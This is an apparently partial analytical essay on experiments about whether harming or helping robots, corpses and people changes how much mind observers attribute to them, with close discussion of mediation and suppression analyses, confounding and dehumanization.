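Participants who read about the harm attributed more mind to the victim than those who read the harmless version. Each participant read only one version, so contrast between a person's two ratings can't explain the result, though it might explain the results of the experiments on reading about slaughter.

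The range of victims also strengthens the finding. A robot, a vegetative patient and a corpse are so different that it is hard to think of a belief about any one of them that would explain all the results. People might suspect that a vegetative patient is aware, for instance, but few would suspect this of a robot. With the corpse, some readers may have been thinking of the person who died or the grieving family, which could have affected their answers.

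The smallest effect that Ward and colleagues reported was d = 0.38. This is modest, but larger than the effect of reading about slaughter, which was about 0.15 to 0.26 when calculated in a comparable way. Wieringa and colleagues calculated that they would need 294 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38. Later experiments on robots have found smaller effects than the original ones, so 0.38 is probably too high an estimate.

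### Pain as the link

According to the theory, people attribute a mind to a victim because a victim must be able to suffer, so harm should first raise the victim's perceived capacity for pain. Ward and colleagues tested this with mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether one variable could affect another through a third. They found that harm raised ratings of pain, and that people who gave higher pain ratings also attributed more experience and agency to the victim.

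This is the pattern the theory implies, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of harm because the researchers randomly assigned whether people read about harm, not whether they believed that George feels pain. Some people may be more willing than others to see minds in machines, and they would give higher ratings for pain, fear and planning alike. The analysis also can't establish that the perception of pain came first. A reader might first see George as conscious in general and infer from this that it can be hurt.

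Participants also rated the victims higher on capacities that suffering doesn't require. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes the result as surprising, because the victims gained "full" minds, with emotions, hunger, self-control and planning. The word "full" exaggerates the change, since a rise in ratings across many capacities doesn't mean that participants came to think a corpse could plan.

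The theory explains the rise in perceived pain much more clearly than the rise in agency, such as self-control, because a victim needs to be able to feel but not to plan. Gray and Wegner (2009) found, in seven studies of what they call moral typecasting, that people see the recipients of good and evil as less capable of doing good or evil themselves. If harm makes George a moral patient, we might expect its perceived agency to fall. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a reader can think that a robot makes plans without thinking it capable of wrongdoing. Agency might rise just because people assume that an entity with one mental capacity has others too, which would fit the finding that a single dimension captured most of the variation in the 2007 survey.

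### Deliberate and accidental harm

A simpler explanation of these results is that damage draws attention to whatever it damages. In the robot story, the word "sensors" may remind readers that George can detect things, and from there it is easy to imagine George feeling the scalpel. A patient without food may likewise make readers think about hunger.

Ward and colleagues found that unintended harm did not have the same effect on perceived mind as intended harm. This counts against the simpler explanation that harm raises perceived mind by drawing attention to the victim's body, since accidents do that too. The finding fits the theory better, because an accident has no wrongdoer and so gives people no partial moral template to complete.

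Intention also seems to affect how people understand pain. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) cites an earlier study in which electric shocks hurt more when they were intentional. If intention can change how much pain people feel, it could plausibly change how much pain they see in somebody else.

Küster and Swiderska also suggest that the experiments on mindless victims may have had floor effects, meaning that many ratings were already so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly fall. A floor cannot create a difference between two groups by itself, because if harm had no effect, both groups would give similar low ratings. But if harm made some readers see more mind in George and others see less, the average would reflect the increases and miss most of the decreases, because many of the readers who saw less mind would have chosen the lowest answer anyway.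 The experiments are therefore much better at detecting a rise in perceived mind than a fall. Ratings did fall in a fifth experiment, in which the victim was a fully conscious woman.

### Does morality create minds?

Ward summed up the findings by saying that minds don't create morality and that "morality creates minds". The experiments support only the second claim. When researchers changed the moral content of a story, ratings of the victim's mind changed too. The experiments didn't test whether perceived minds also affect moral judgment, so they give no reason to reject that more familiar view.

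Other experiments suggest that perceived mind also affects people's willingness to harm. Wieringa and colleagues cite a study in which participants hesitated more to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading a story about its preferences and experiences. In another, people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save humans when they attributed feelings to it. Schein and Gray propose a "dyadic loop" in which seeing suffering makes people more likely to judge an act wrong, which in turn makes them more likely to see suffering.

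A loop of this kind would matter in disputes about abortion or end-of-life care, where people disagree about both what is right and who has a mind. The Association for Psychological Science infers that research on the real mental capacities of a fetus or a comatose patient is unlikely to settle these disputes. That goes further than the experiments, in which participants read short stories about strangers and shifted their ratings somewhat. The experiments didn't test whether people would ignore good evidence about a patient's brain, or whether the change in ratings would last until the next day.

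### Victims of seemingly harmless wrongs

If dyadic completion is a general habit, people should also perceive victims when there is no robot or patient to see as one. Some acts, such as cooking and eating a pet that died in an accident, seem wrong to many people even though nobody seems to get hurt. Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) studied reactions to such acts in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* and found that immoral acts can lead people to perceive more pain and suffering even when the description includes no victim.

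The researchers found that participants saw more victims when they had to answer quickly than when they could take their time. This is evidence against the possibility that people make up these victims afterwards to justify their disgust at an act when they can't say why it is wrong. Searching for a victim takes some effort, so if people were doing that, they should name more victims when they have time to think.

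The time-pressure result is good evidence that seeing a victim can be a fast first reaction, and that people stop seeing some victims when they think about it. It is also a reason to expect only modest effects in the robot experiments that followed, where readers had time to remember that George is a machine. But the result is about whether people see a victim, and it doesn't directly show how much mind they see in one. For example, a participant who says that eating a pet has a victim may mean the family that loved it.

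Critics writing on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology object to this vagueness and accuse Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch". They argue that Gray and his colleagues seem to make a bold claim about harm, but then define harm so broadly that it covers damage to groups, institutions and even spiritual things. Under that definition, almost anything people disapprove of counts as harmful. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admire the theory's simplicity but doubt that a template with one agent and one patient can explain several known patterns of moral judgment.

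These objections damage dyadic morality as a theory of all moral judgment more than they damage the harm-made mind. Ward and colleagues asked about a particular victim and specific capacities such as pain, so a loose definition of harm can't have produced their results. Even if people see some wrongs as victimless, stabbing a robot could still make them see more mind in it. The objections do weaken the proposed explanation, because if people can judge an act wrong without seeing a victim, it is less clear why they would need to see one in George.

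### Wounded faces

Swiderska and Küster (2018), in *Avatars in Pain*, used pictures instead of stories. They showed participants computer-generated faces, some robotic and some humanlike, with or without a wound. Participants attributed more mind to the wounded faces than to the unharmed ones, both robotic and humanlike, regardless of how much mind they saw in the unharmed version.

Pictures have an advantage over stories because a face gives an immediate impression, while a written story makes people think deliberately about what is happening. Pictures also avoid the influence of loaded words. The statistical link with pain appeared again. Perceived pain could account for the rise in experience, and pain and empathy together could account for the rise in agency.

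Perceived mind rose for the wounded faces, which appears to be a successful replication, but the harm did not look intentional. This is a problem for dyadic completion. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, unintended harm lacked the usual effect, and the theory explains this by the absence of a wrongdoer.

A defender of the theory could reply that completion works in both directions, so viewers who saw a wounded face may have imagined an attacker. Even if so, this would not explain the rise in perceived mind. The viewers would have imagined an agent only after seeing a suffering patient, so something else must have made them see the suffering.

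A simpler explanation is that people see wounds as signs of pain. They have learned from their own bodies and other people's that burns and cuts hurt, and they may apply this to any face that looks enough like a living one. This explanation does not require people to judge that someone did wrong. It also suggests why pictures and stories could have different effects, since a visible wound is a much stronger sign of pain than a sentence about damaged circuits. Harm may therefore raise perceived mind in at least two ways, by suggesting a wrong or by looking painful. Experiments that show or describe intentional injury will usually involve both.

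### Imagining helping a robot

Harm might not be necessary to raise perceived mind. If people see a mind in whatever occupies the role of patient, kindness should have a similar effect, because somebody has to benefit from it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this idea in Japan. They sent an online survey to their own and their assistants' acquaintances, and kept 129 people after removing those who hadn't finished or seemed inattentive. Half of the participants were 20 or younger.

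Participants read about a relative's humanlike housework robot that had broken down. The researchers varied who acted, the participant ("you") or the relative, and whether that person repaired the robot or merely moved it to the next room. Participants then rated the robot on the eighteen capacities from the 2007 survey. The researchers were most interested in pleasure. They reasoned that someone who receives help has to be able to enjoy it, just as a victim has to be able to feel pain.

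People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it was more capable of pleasure than did people who imagined moving it (p = .004). Repairs by the relative made no detectable difference (p = .87). These two results differed significantly (p = .035), so the participant's role in the story probably mattered.

The effect was weaker for experience as a whole. Among people who imagined acting themselves, the repair raised the average experience score, but not significantly (p = .087). This fits the idea that different acts call for different capacities. It could also mean that the effect is small and that about thirty people per version were too few to measure it well.

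Imagining the repair also made participants agree more that the robot had moral rights, and made them more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked. Perceived pleasure could statistically account for both effects. Imagining the repair did not affect participants' reluctance to hit the robot with a bat.

Participants may have judged the repaired robot more capable than the moved one because only the repaired one worked. If that were the whole explanation, however, the relative's repair should also have raised the ratings, since it left the robot in the same condition.

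Tanibe and colleagues offer a different explanation. People pay more attention to their own intentions than to other people's. Someone who imagines doing the repair is therefore more aware of being a moral agent, and so has a greater need for a patient who benefits.

The need to justify effort could produce the same pattern. A person who imagines taking the trouble to fix a machine may like to think the machine appreciates it, while a person who watches a relative do the work has nothing to justify. This explanation resembles the dissonance argument, but here the wish to feel good about one's own behavior would raise perceived mind instead of lowering it. The experiment can't separate this explanation from dyadic completion.

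### What the effect of help means for harm

Dyadic morality can easily account for an effect of help. Gray and Wegner had defined moral patients as targets of good as well as evil before anyone ran the experiment on repair. Gray and colleagues accept that moral judgments also apply to good deeds, and they explain in a footnote that they focus on wrongdoing because most psychological research does. Küster and Swiderska conclude that, if dyadic morality is right, nearly any moral act toward a patient should increase its perceived experience.

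If repairing a robot and stabbing it both raise its perceived mind, then the theory is more general and harm is less special to it. The study's title, "The Harm-Made Mind", is then misleading, because many kinds of moral treatment can have this effect. Ward's own slogan about morality creating minds would be more accurate.

The original experiments also become harder to interpret, because their harmless versions were not all neutral. When Wieringa and colleagues reused the robot story, readers rated the caretaker's re-oiling 5.14 on a scale from wrong to right, where 4 is the midpoint. Tanibe and colleagues' participants gave the repair a similar rating, 5.36 on a scale from bad to good, and gave moving the robot 4.16. So readers of the original story may have seen the re-oiling as help. If help raises perceived mind, comparing stabbing with re-oiling would underestimate the effect of harm,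 because both groups would see more mind in George than people who had read about no moral act.

This may not matter much for readers who only observe the act. Tanibe and colleagues found no effect of help when participants merely watched it, whereas the readers of Ward and colleagues' stories were all observers and did respond to harm. Harm may affect observers more than help does, but the difference could also come from the strength of the acts. Stabbing a robot out of envy is much more dramatic than fixing one. Readers rated the stabbing almost three points lower than re-oiling, while repair was rated only about one point higher than moving the robot. A heroic rescue might affect observers even if a routine repair doesn't.

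Perhaps the most serious problem with expecting perceived mind to rise after both harm and help is that this theory is harder to distinguish from a much simpler one. People may see more mind in anything that someone treats as a social partner. A caretaker who attacks a robot out of envy of its creator treats it rather like a rival, and a person who nurses a broken robot back to health treats it rather like a medical patient. Talking to a robot or playing chess with it might have the same effect, although neither is especially good or bad.

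Dyadic morality implies that harm should mainly raise perceived pain, help should mainly raise perceived pleasure, and a friendly game of chess with a robot should have less effect than either. Testing this would take an experiment with all three conditions and a control condition in which nobody interacts with the robot. Tanibe and colleagues had no harm condition, and Ward and colleagues' robot story compared harm only with good care.

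## The case that both happen at once

Someone who reads about a man stabbing a robot might immediately feel that the robot has suffered, then remember that it is a machine and decide that nobody got hurt. The quick reaction would increase the mind that person sees in the robot, and the slower one would reduce it. If the two were about equally strong, the average rating of the robot's mind would not change, even though both reactions had occurred.

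Wieringa and colleagues suggested something like this after two experiments with the robot George gave an unexpected result. Their evidence is a suppression effect, a statistical pattern in which a positive indirect effect and a negative direct effect cancel out. It appeared in both experiments but can also arise when nobody has denied the robot a mind.

### Repeating the robot experiment

Wieringa and colleagues wanted to replicate the original robot study and to test whether harm has a larger effect when a robot can show emotions. They preregistered both experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. They recruited participants online and excluded some, mainly for rushing, which left 429 people in the first experiment and 677 in the second.

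Each participant read about one of two versions of George. One could detect and show emotions, as in the original story. The other could make the same several thousand movements but had no emotional abilities. Participants then read about either the re-oiling or the stabbing. In the second experiment, Dr. Richardson stabbed the robot because he was bored with keeping it running, and he knew he was harming it.

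The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall mind score excludes the question about pain.

| Experiment | Robot | Pain after care | Pain after stabbing | Overall mind after care | Overall mind after stabbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| First | No emotions | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Second | Shows emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 3.39 |
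| Second | No emotions | 1.34 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

The stabbing raised pain ratings by about 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. Both increases were statistically significant but small. Partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that the stabbing explained after setting aside the other influences in the analysis, was .01 and .02. Calculated from the average ratings, d was about 0.20 and 0.29, although the significance tests used transformed ratings, which would put the first figure nearer 0.24. The harm-made mind effect therefore appeared for pain, but it was weaker than in the original study, where the smallest effect was 0.38. Even the stabbed robot that showed emotions got an average pain rating of only 2.95.

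Describing George as emotional raised pain ratings two to three times as much as the stabbing did, but it did not reliably change the effect of the stabbing. In the second experiment, the stabbing raised pain ratings more for the emotional robot than for the other one, but the difference was not significant. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different models predict the data, favored the model without such a difference by about four to one.

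This was surprising because Wieringa and colleagues had suspected that the "surprising emotional capabilities" in the original story explained why its effect was larger than in later studies. They point out that the word "sensors" may have suggested that both robots could feel, which would have weakened the contrast between them. Videos of real robots might give a clearer answer.

Overall mind did not change reliably in either experiment, whereas in *The Harm-Made Mind* people attributed more mind in general to the stabbed robot, as well as more capacity for pain. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a modest change. The confidence interval for the effect of harm on overall mind ran from -0.25 to 0.15 points in the first experiment and from -0.17 to 0.15 in the second. A fall of 0.15 points, about what Jacobs and colleagues found when meat-eaters read about slaughter, is within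 both intervals.

### How two effects can cancel

Researchers use mediation analysis to divide the total effect of one thing on another into two parts that add up to the whole (Kenny, 2025). The indirect effect passes through something in between, called the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest.

The two parts can work in opposite directions. Suppose someone takes up running. Running burns energy, which lowers their weight, but it also makes them hungry, and the extra food raises it. If burning the energy would take off two kilos and the extra food puts two back on, their weight stays the same. It would be wrong to conclude that running has no effect on weight.

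In the experiments with George, the mediator was perceived pain. In the first experiment, the stabbing raised pain ratings by about 0.30 points, and each extra point of pain went with roughly 0.43 extra points of overall mind. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.13. In the second experiment, the corresponding figures were about 0.41 and 0.49, which give an indirect effect of 0.20.

To find the direct effect, the analysis in effect compares people who gave George the same pain rating but read different stories. Among such people, those who had read about the stabbing saw less mind in George in other respects, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. The sums are:

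- **First experiment:** 0.13 - 0.18 = -0.05
- **Second experiment:** 0.20 - 0.21 = -0.01

All four numbers on the left are significant, but the total effects on the right are close to zero and not significant. Wieringa and colleagues inferred that harm had both raised and lowered the mind people saw in George. They described the lowering as possible dehumanization, which means seeing or treating someone as lacking human qualities, including a full mind.

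When they analyzed the two dimensions of mind separately, the pattern was clear only for experience. The indirect effects on experience were 0.15 and 0.25, and the direct effects were -0.19 and -0.22. The direct effects on agency were also negative, but neither was significant. This difference could mean that readers specifically denied the robot's feelings. It could also arise because pain ratings were much more closely linked to experience than to agency, which makes the indirect effect on agency small and leaves little for a direct effect to cancel.

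### A negative effect without denial

The direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect. If the total is zero and the indirect effect is 0.20, the direct effect is -0.20. So if the stabbing raised pain ratings and changed nothing else, the analysis would still produce a negative direct effect, as long as people who see more pain in a robot also tend to see more mind in it.

To illustrate, in an invented example, three kinds of reader differ in how willing they are to see minds in machines. Reading about the stabbing raises everyone's pain rating by one point but does not change their ratings of other capacities, such as joy or planning.

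| Reader | Pain after care | Pain after stabbing | Other capacities, after either story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Undecided | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Willing | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |

Among readers who gave a pain rating of 2, those who read about care are undecided readers, and they rate the other capacities 2.5. Those who read about the stabbing are skeptics, and they rate the other capacities 2.0. Nobody's view of the other capacities changed, but harm appears to have lowered these ratings by half a point because the analysis compared two different kinds of people.

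The real figures are very close to this pattern. If the stabbing had left overall mind unchanged, the direct effects would have been -0.13 and -0.20. Wieringa and colleagues found -0.18 and -0.21, so the arithmetic accounts for most of the negative effect in the first experiment and nearly all of it in the second. Finding the pattern twice makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because the arithmetic would produce the same pattern in both experiments.

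In Kenny's terms, the example violates the assumption of no confounding, which is that nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome. A general willingness to see minds in machines would influence both, and Wieringa and colleagues cite research showing that people differ in this willingness. The original study's analysis of pain had the same weakness. Kenny reports that in a sample of 50 mediation studies published in 2002, only seven mentioned confounding.

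Wieringa and colleagues also assumed that harm affects perceived pain, which then affects perceived mind. A model in which perceived mind comes before perceived pain fits the same ratings equally well. In that model, harm has almost no effect on George's perceived mind and a simple positive effect on its perceived pain, with no opposing processes. Cintron and Thoemmes discuss this general problem in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, where several causal models fit the same three variables and the data can't show which is right.

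Wieringa and colleagues measured pain with a single question, so the ratings probably contain a good deal of noise, but this weakness does not favor the skeptic. According to *Traditional Approach*, a chapter on mediation in an online statistics guide, noise in a mediator pushes the estimated direct effect upward when the indirect effect is positive. Noise alone would therefore not create a spurious negative effect, and it might hide part of a real one.

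Researchers on other subjects have interpreted similar patterns more cautiously. *Sense of purpose and internet gaming disorder symptoms among college students* found that students with a stronger sense of purpose had fewer symptoms of gaming disorder, but once the analysis included self-control, the remaining link was slightly positive. The researchers declined to conclude that a sense of purpose makes gaming problems worse, because a suppression pattern alone isn't enough to identify a psychological mechanism.

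The arithmetic doesn't rule out that readers denied George some mental capacities. If seeing pain in a robot leads people to see other capacities in it, as the full account of dyadic completion claims, then the rise in perceived pain should have raised perceived mind as well, and something must have held it down. But a simpler explanation is that the story made readers slightly more open to the idea that George feels pain and didn't change their other views of him.

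An experiment could test this by changing how much pain readers perceive in George without describing any harm to him. Researchers might tell some readers that George's sensors register damage as pain, then check whether ratings of joy, memory and planning also rise. Describing George as emotional did raise both perceived pain and perceived mind overall, but that description also gave readers direct reasons to see other feelings in the robot, so the result doesn't answer the question.

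### Why readers might deny a robot's mind

Wieringa and colleagues suggest three reasons why readers may have denied George some of its mind, but say their data can't show which is right.

One explanation is that people dehumanize a victim to justify harm, as meat-eaters may do with animals. The researchers support this with evidence that people are willing to violate moral principles with robots partly because they believe robots can't suffer. However, the readers had not hurt George and gained nothing from the stabbing. They could also easily condemn Dr. Richardson instead of justifying the stabbing, and in both experiments their average rating of it was well on the "wrong" side of the scale.

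The changes in specific capacities also fit this explanation poorly. A person who wants to excuse a stabbing has most to gain by denying that it hurts, yet pain is the one capacity whose rating clearly rose. Denying a robot subtler feelings such as pride or embarrassment does little to excuse hurting it. Still, readers may deny George those feelings because the story makes pain hard to dismiss, and so think of George as a lesser being that happens to feel pain.

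The two-speed explanation most clearly allows harm to both raise and lower the mind that the same reader sees in an entity. Dyadic completion would be quick and automatic, and denial would follow once the reader had time to reflect. Wieringa and colleagues note that their participants had plenty of time. The cut-offs for removing hasty participants imply that a typical session took about four and a half minutes in the first experiment and eight in the second.

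As support, they cite the earlier finding that people saw fewer victims in seemingly harmless wrongs when they could take their time. But reflection can reduce perceived mind without any wish to justify harm, since a reader may remember that robots are made of metal and wires. Such a correction would remove some or all of the increase caused by the story, but the reader would need some further motive to see less mind in the robot than in one that nobody had stabbed.

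The third suggestion is about discomfort with the robot itself. Psychologists use the term "uncanny valley of mind" for the eerie feeling people can get from machines that recognize and respond to emotions. Wieringa and colleagues cite research in which people seemed to cope with this feeling by denying that the machine had a mind. A story that makes a robot seem able to suffer might have the same effect.

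This explanation has the advantage of applying to observers, who can find a robot creepy without having done anything to it. It also implies stronger denial for the emotional George, which should be the eerier of the two. In the second experiment, the stabbing lowered that robot's average score for overall mind from 3.58 to 3.39 and raised the score of the robot without emotions from 2.00 to 2.17. In the first experiment, though, the emotional robot's score fell by only 0.06 and the other's did not change. Wieringa and colleagues did not measure eeriness, so there is no direct evidence that it played a part.

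The difference between the stabbed and re-oiled robots could also arise without any denial of mind. If readers see maintenance as kindness, it may raise George's perceived capacity for pleasure without affecting its perceived capacity for pain. The stabbed robot would then seem to have less mind for its level of pain, but only because the re-oiled robot had gained some. Wieringa and colleagues think this is unlikely, since Tanibe and colleagues found no such effect when somebody else did the repair. Still, they recommend that future experiments include a version in which the caretaker does nothing to the robot.

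Research on how much people like robots has found a similar pattern. In two online experiments, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2023, *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*) showed participants a robot in either a harmful or a harmless situation. People felt more empathy for the robot in the harmful situation, and those who felt more empathy liked it more. After accounting for empathy, however, the harmful situation made people like the robot less.

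This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the story about George. But people who readily empathize with robots probably also tend to like them, so the analysis has the same problem with confounding. A harmed robot may also be less likeable because, for example, it looks weak or damaged. The negative effect in these experiments is not evidence of mind denial, since liking a robot is different from seeing a mind in it.

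### Different reactions in different readers

Harm could also raise perceived mind for some people and lower it for others, so that the average hardly moves. Some readers might see more mind in George after the stabbing, while others dismiss the idea and see less. Wieringa and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed only group averages, and that findings about groups do not always hold for individuals.

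If the stabbing raised some readers' ratings of mind and lowered others', ratings should vary more after the stabbing than after the re-oiling. The results are weak evidence of this. The standard deviation of overall mind was larger after the stabbing in all four comparisons, but in three of them the difference was tiny, such as 1.17 against 1.11. The largest difference was for the robot without emotions in the second experiment, at 0.92 against 0.73.

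This is weak evidence, because ratings near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary, and that robot's average rating was only 2.00 after the re-oiling. If the stabbing led some readers to see more mind in the robot and had no effect on the others, the spread would increase even though nobody saw less mind in it.

The opposite changes for the two robots in the second experiment could be another sign that harm has different effects in different cases. The changes differ by 0.36 points. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, that is a little over twice the standard error, which would usually be just enough to count as significant. But Wieringa and colleagues had not predicted the difference, and the first experiment showed almost no such difference, so it would need to be replicated before anyone should rely on it.

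Researchers could have the same people rate George before and after the stabbing to see whether individual ratings moved in different directions. As in the experiments on meat, people who give repeated ratings might guess the purpose of the study or exaggerate a contrast. Their ratings also wouldn't reveal two opposing reactions that canceled out within a single reader, since only the final rating would be visible. Researchers would need to control how long people think to catch a quick reaction before a slower one replaces it.

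### Fast and deliberate judgments

Wieringa and colleagues suggest that future experiments either suppress or encourage reflection. In one such experiment, participants could watch someone either harm a robot or leave it alone. Some would then have to answer quickly while doing another mental task, and others would deliberate first. The time pressure and the extra task should make the first group rely mostly on their first impression.

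If the two-speed explanation is right, harm should raise perceived mind through perceived pain, especially when people answer quickly. When people have time to think, harm should also lead them to dehumanize the robot, which should lower its perceived mind. Researchers could measure dehumanization separately and test it as a mediator. In the experiments with George, dehumanization was only one possible interpretation of the effect that remained after accounting for pain.

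If harm raised perceived pain only among people who answered quickly, the rise would look like a fleeting impression that reflection removes. If harm also raised it among people who answered slowly, the impression that the entity suffers would have to last longer than the explanation suggests.

The best evidence that people later justify the harm would be that it lowered perceived mind through dehumanization after deliberation but not under cognitive load. If this effect were absent or reversed after deliberation, the two-speed explanation would lose support for its slower process. If deliberation only brought overall ratings of the harmed robot back to the level of the unharmed one, people might have remembered that it was a machine rather than justified the harm.

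The experiment would have to be large. A comparison between two groups of 80 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is at least about 0.45, and the effects of harm on George's perceived pain were well below that. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 would require nearly 400 people per group. Showing that deliberation changes such an effect would require even more people.

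Both paths would also depend on the usual assumptions of mediation analysis. A general attitude toward machines may make some people more likely to see pain in a robot, less likely to dehumanize it, and more likely to see a mind in it. Putting people under time pressure wouldn't remove this confounding.

If no justification appeared, a supporter of the explanation could reply that people who only watch harm have no reason to justify it. Someone who had damaged the robot might still react as predicted, first sensing that it suffered and then persuading themselves that it hadn't. But if the two-speed explanation applies only to people with a reason to justify the harm, it no longer explains the original suppression effect, because the readers of the story about George had no such reason either.

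### Research since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the suppression effect in 2025 or 2026. Newer studies of robot abuse have mostly measured other reactions. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robots being physically mistreated. The robots varied in how human they looked. The study measured anger and social distance, which is how close people are willing to be to someone, rather than perceived mind. It found that a robot's humanlike qualities affected whether people gave it moral consideration, while people's moral values affected how they reasoned about it.

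*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) examines the related question of whether people become more protective of an abused robot as it becomes more humanlike, or whether eeriness interrupts the trend. If eeriness made people less protective, that would be some indirect support for the third explanation for the suppression effect. But protecting a robot is different from seeing a mind in it, so even a clear result wouldn't show that people deny a robot's mind because it unsettles them.

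Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes later tests by Wieringa in which participants shook a robot themselves. Most people were happy to shake a silent robot to get out of a boring task, but chose the task when the robot made pitiful sounds. The sounds gave them a reason, separate from the shaking, to feel sorry for the robot. Testing whether the shaking itself changed the mind they saw in the robot would require comparing ratings of robots that made the same sounds with and without mistreatment.

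## Whether the victim's starting level of mind decides the direction

Ward and colleagues noticed that their findings on robots and corpses conflicted with research on dehumanization. To reconcile the two, they argue in *The Harm-Made Mind* that the effect of harm depends on the victim's "preexisting mental status". Harm leads people to see more mind in a victim they had thought mindless and less in one they already thought conscious. If this is right, a stabbed robot should seem to have more mind and a slaughtered cow less, even if the people judging them have the same motives.

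### Sharon and her boss

The evidence for this came from their fifth experiment, in which participants read about Sharon, a fully conscious adult whose boss either physically abused her or behaved normally. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who read about the abuse thought Sharon was less able to feel pain and attributed less mind to her overall.

The result is almost the reverse of the one for Ann, the patient in a persistent vegetative state. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* reports that readers attributed more mind to Ann when the nurse was starving her for money promised by a relative, even though the story described her as unresponsive, unable to feel pain and not expected to recover.

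Dyadic completion can explain only half of this contrast. Ann doesn't seem able to suffer, so readers who see a wrong infer a mind that can. Sharon obviously can suffer, so readers have nothing to infer and her ratings should stay about the same, yet they fell. Ward and colleagues attribute the drop to dehumanization, which they think happens only to victims who "have a mind to begin with". This is partly a matter of logic, since people can't deny a mind they never saw. But it doesn't explain why readers, who were only observers, would want to deny Sharon's mind.

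The fall in Sharon's perceived sensitivity to pain is especially puzzling. According to moral typecasting, people see victims as less able to act, so a fall in her perceived agency would make sense. But the theory also links victims with feeling, so people should see an abused woman as at least as sensitive to pain as anyone else. Readers may have taken the question to be about toughness, and assumed that someone who puts up with abuse must have a high tolerance for pain. If so, they would have rated her as less sensitive without thinking of her as less human.

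Sharon differs from Ann and George in more than her starting level of mind. She has a job, she might be able to leave or complain, and her boss hurts her in a different way. To isolate the effect of the starting level, researchers would have to describe the same harm to victims who differ only in how much mind people see in them beforehand. Live Science reports that Ward and colleagues recommended looking for the threshold at which people stop humanizing victims and start dehumanizing them.

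### Tasers, flowers and burned faces

Küster and Swiderska came closer to this by showing participants the same harm done to a human or a robotic victim. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated picture of a human or robotic avatar's face with a neutral expression. The face either had a burn on one side or did not, and a hand in front of it either pointed a taser or held out a flower. Participants rated the avatar on nine items, such as fear, pleasure and being conscious of itself, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score for mind.

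Following Ward and colleagues, they predicted that harm would make people see more mind in the robot and less in the human. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Picture | No wound | Wound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human avatar, taser | 4.19 | 4.42 | +0.23 |
| Human avatar, flower | 4.05 | 5.37 | +1.32 |
| Robotic avatar, taser | 2.00 | 2.28 | +0.28 |
| Robotic avatar, flower | 2.26 | 2.42 | +0.16 |

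The wound raised perceived mind overall (p = .01), and the average rose in all four comparisons. Ratings of pain followed the same pattern. The effect of the wound did not differ significantly between the human and the robot (p = .139), so the predicted reversal did not appear.

Küster and Swiderska caution that their sample may have been too small to reveal subtle interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. They had planned for an 80% chance of detecting small to medium effects. But low statistical power is a weak defense of the prediction, because the difference between the avatars was the opposite of what it predicted. Averaged over the taser and flower pictures, the wound raised the human's rating by about 0.8 points and the robot's by about 0.2. If a larger study had found the same difference to be significant, it would have shown that harm adds more perceived mind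 to the victim that started with more.

The taser pictures are the closest to the story about Sharon, since they show someone with bad intentions, but they are less decisive on their own because only about 32 people saw each one. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the wound's true effect on the human in these pictures could be anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 1.1. A moderate fall, which Ward and colleagues' account requires, is therefore still possible.

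There are other reasons not to treat this experiment as a refutation. The pictures didn't show how the face got burned, so participants may have reacted to a sign of pain rather than to a wrong. They also didn't think threatening the robot was very wrong. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they rated pointing a taser at it 3.63, close to the midpoint, compared with 2.29 for the human. If people complete a moral dyad only when they see a clear wrong, they had little reason to do so for the robot.

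Perhaps most importantly, some participants may have seen the human avatar as just another artificial character, as Küster and Swiderska acknowledge. Its average mind rating without a wound was about 4.1, barely above the midpoint, whereas people normally give a human adult nearly the maximum. The experiment is therefore better evidence about victims in the middle of the scale than about victims like Sharon.

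### Kindness and dehumanization

The taser and the flower had no significant effect on the avatars' perceived mind (p = .113), but they did affect dehumanization, which Küster and Swiderska measured separately with five items on, for example, treating the avatar as an object or as a means to an end. Scores averaged about 4.7 with the taser and 3.5 with the flower. The wound, which had raised perceived mind, did not significantly affect dehumanization.

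Dehumanization changed here without a clear change in perceived mind, which is a problem for using dehumanization to explain Sharon's lower ratings. The two measures may capture different things. A participant could think that a person with a taser is treating the victim like an object and still see as much mind in the victim as before.

In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for perceived pain and empathy, the flower was associated with somewhat higher ratings of mind (3.55 against 3.25), and lower dehumanization could explain this. Küster and Swiderska think their findings on intentions fit a dehumanization view better than moral typecasting. However, the exploratory analysis has the same confounding problem as the mediation analysis of the George experiments.

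### Floor and ceiling effects

Even if harm reliably raised ratings of robots and lowered ratings of people, the scale could be partly responsible. Besides floor effects in the first four experiments, Küster and Swiderska suspect a ceiling effect in the fifth, where ratings may already have been too close to the top of the scale to rise much.

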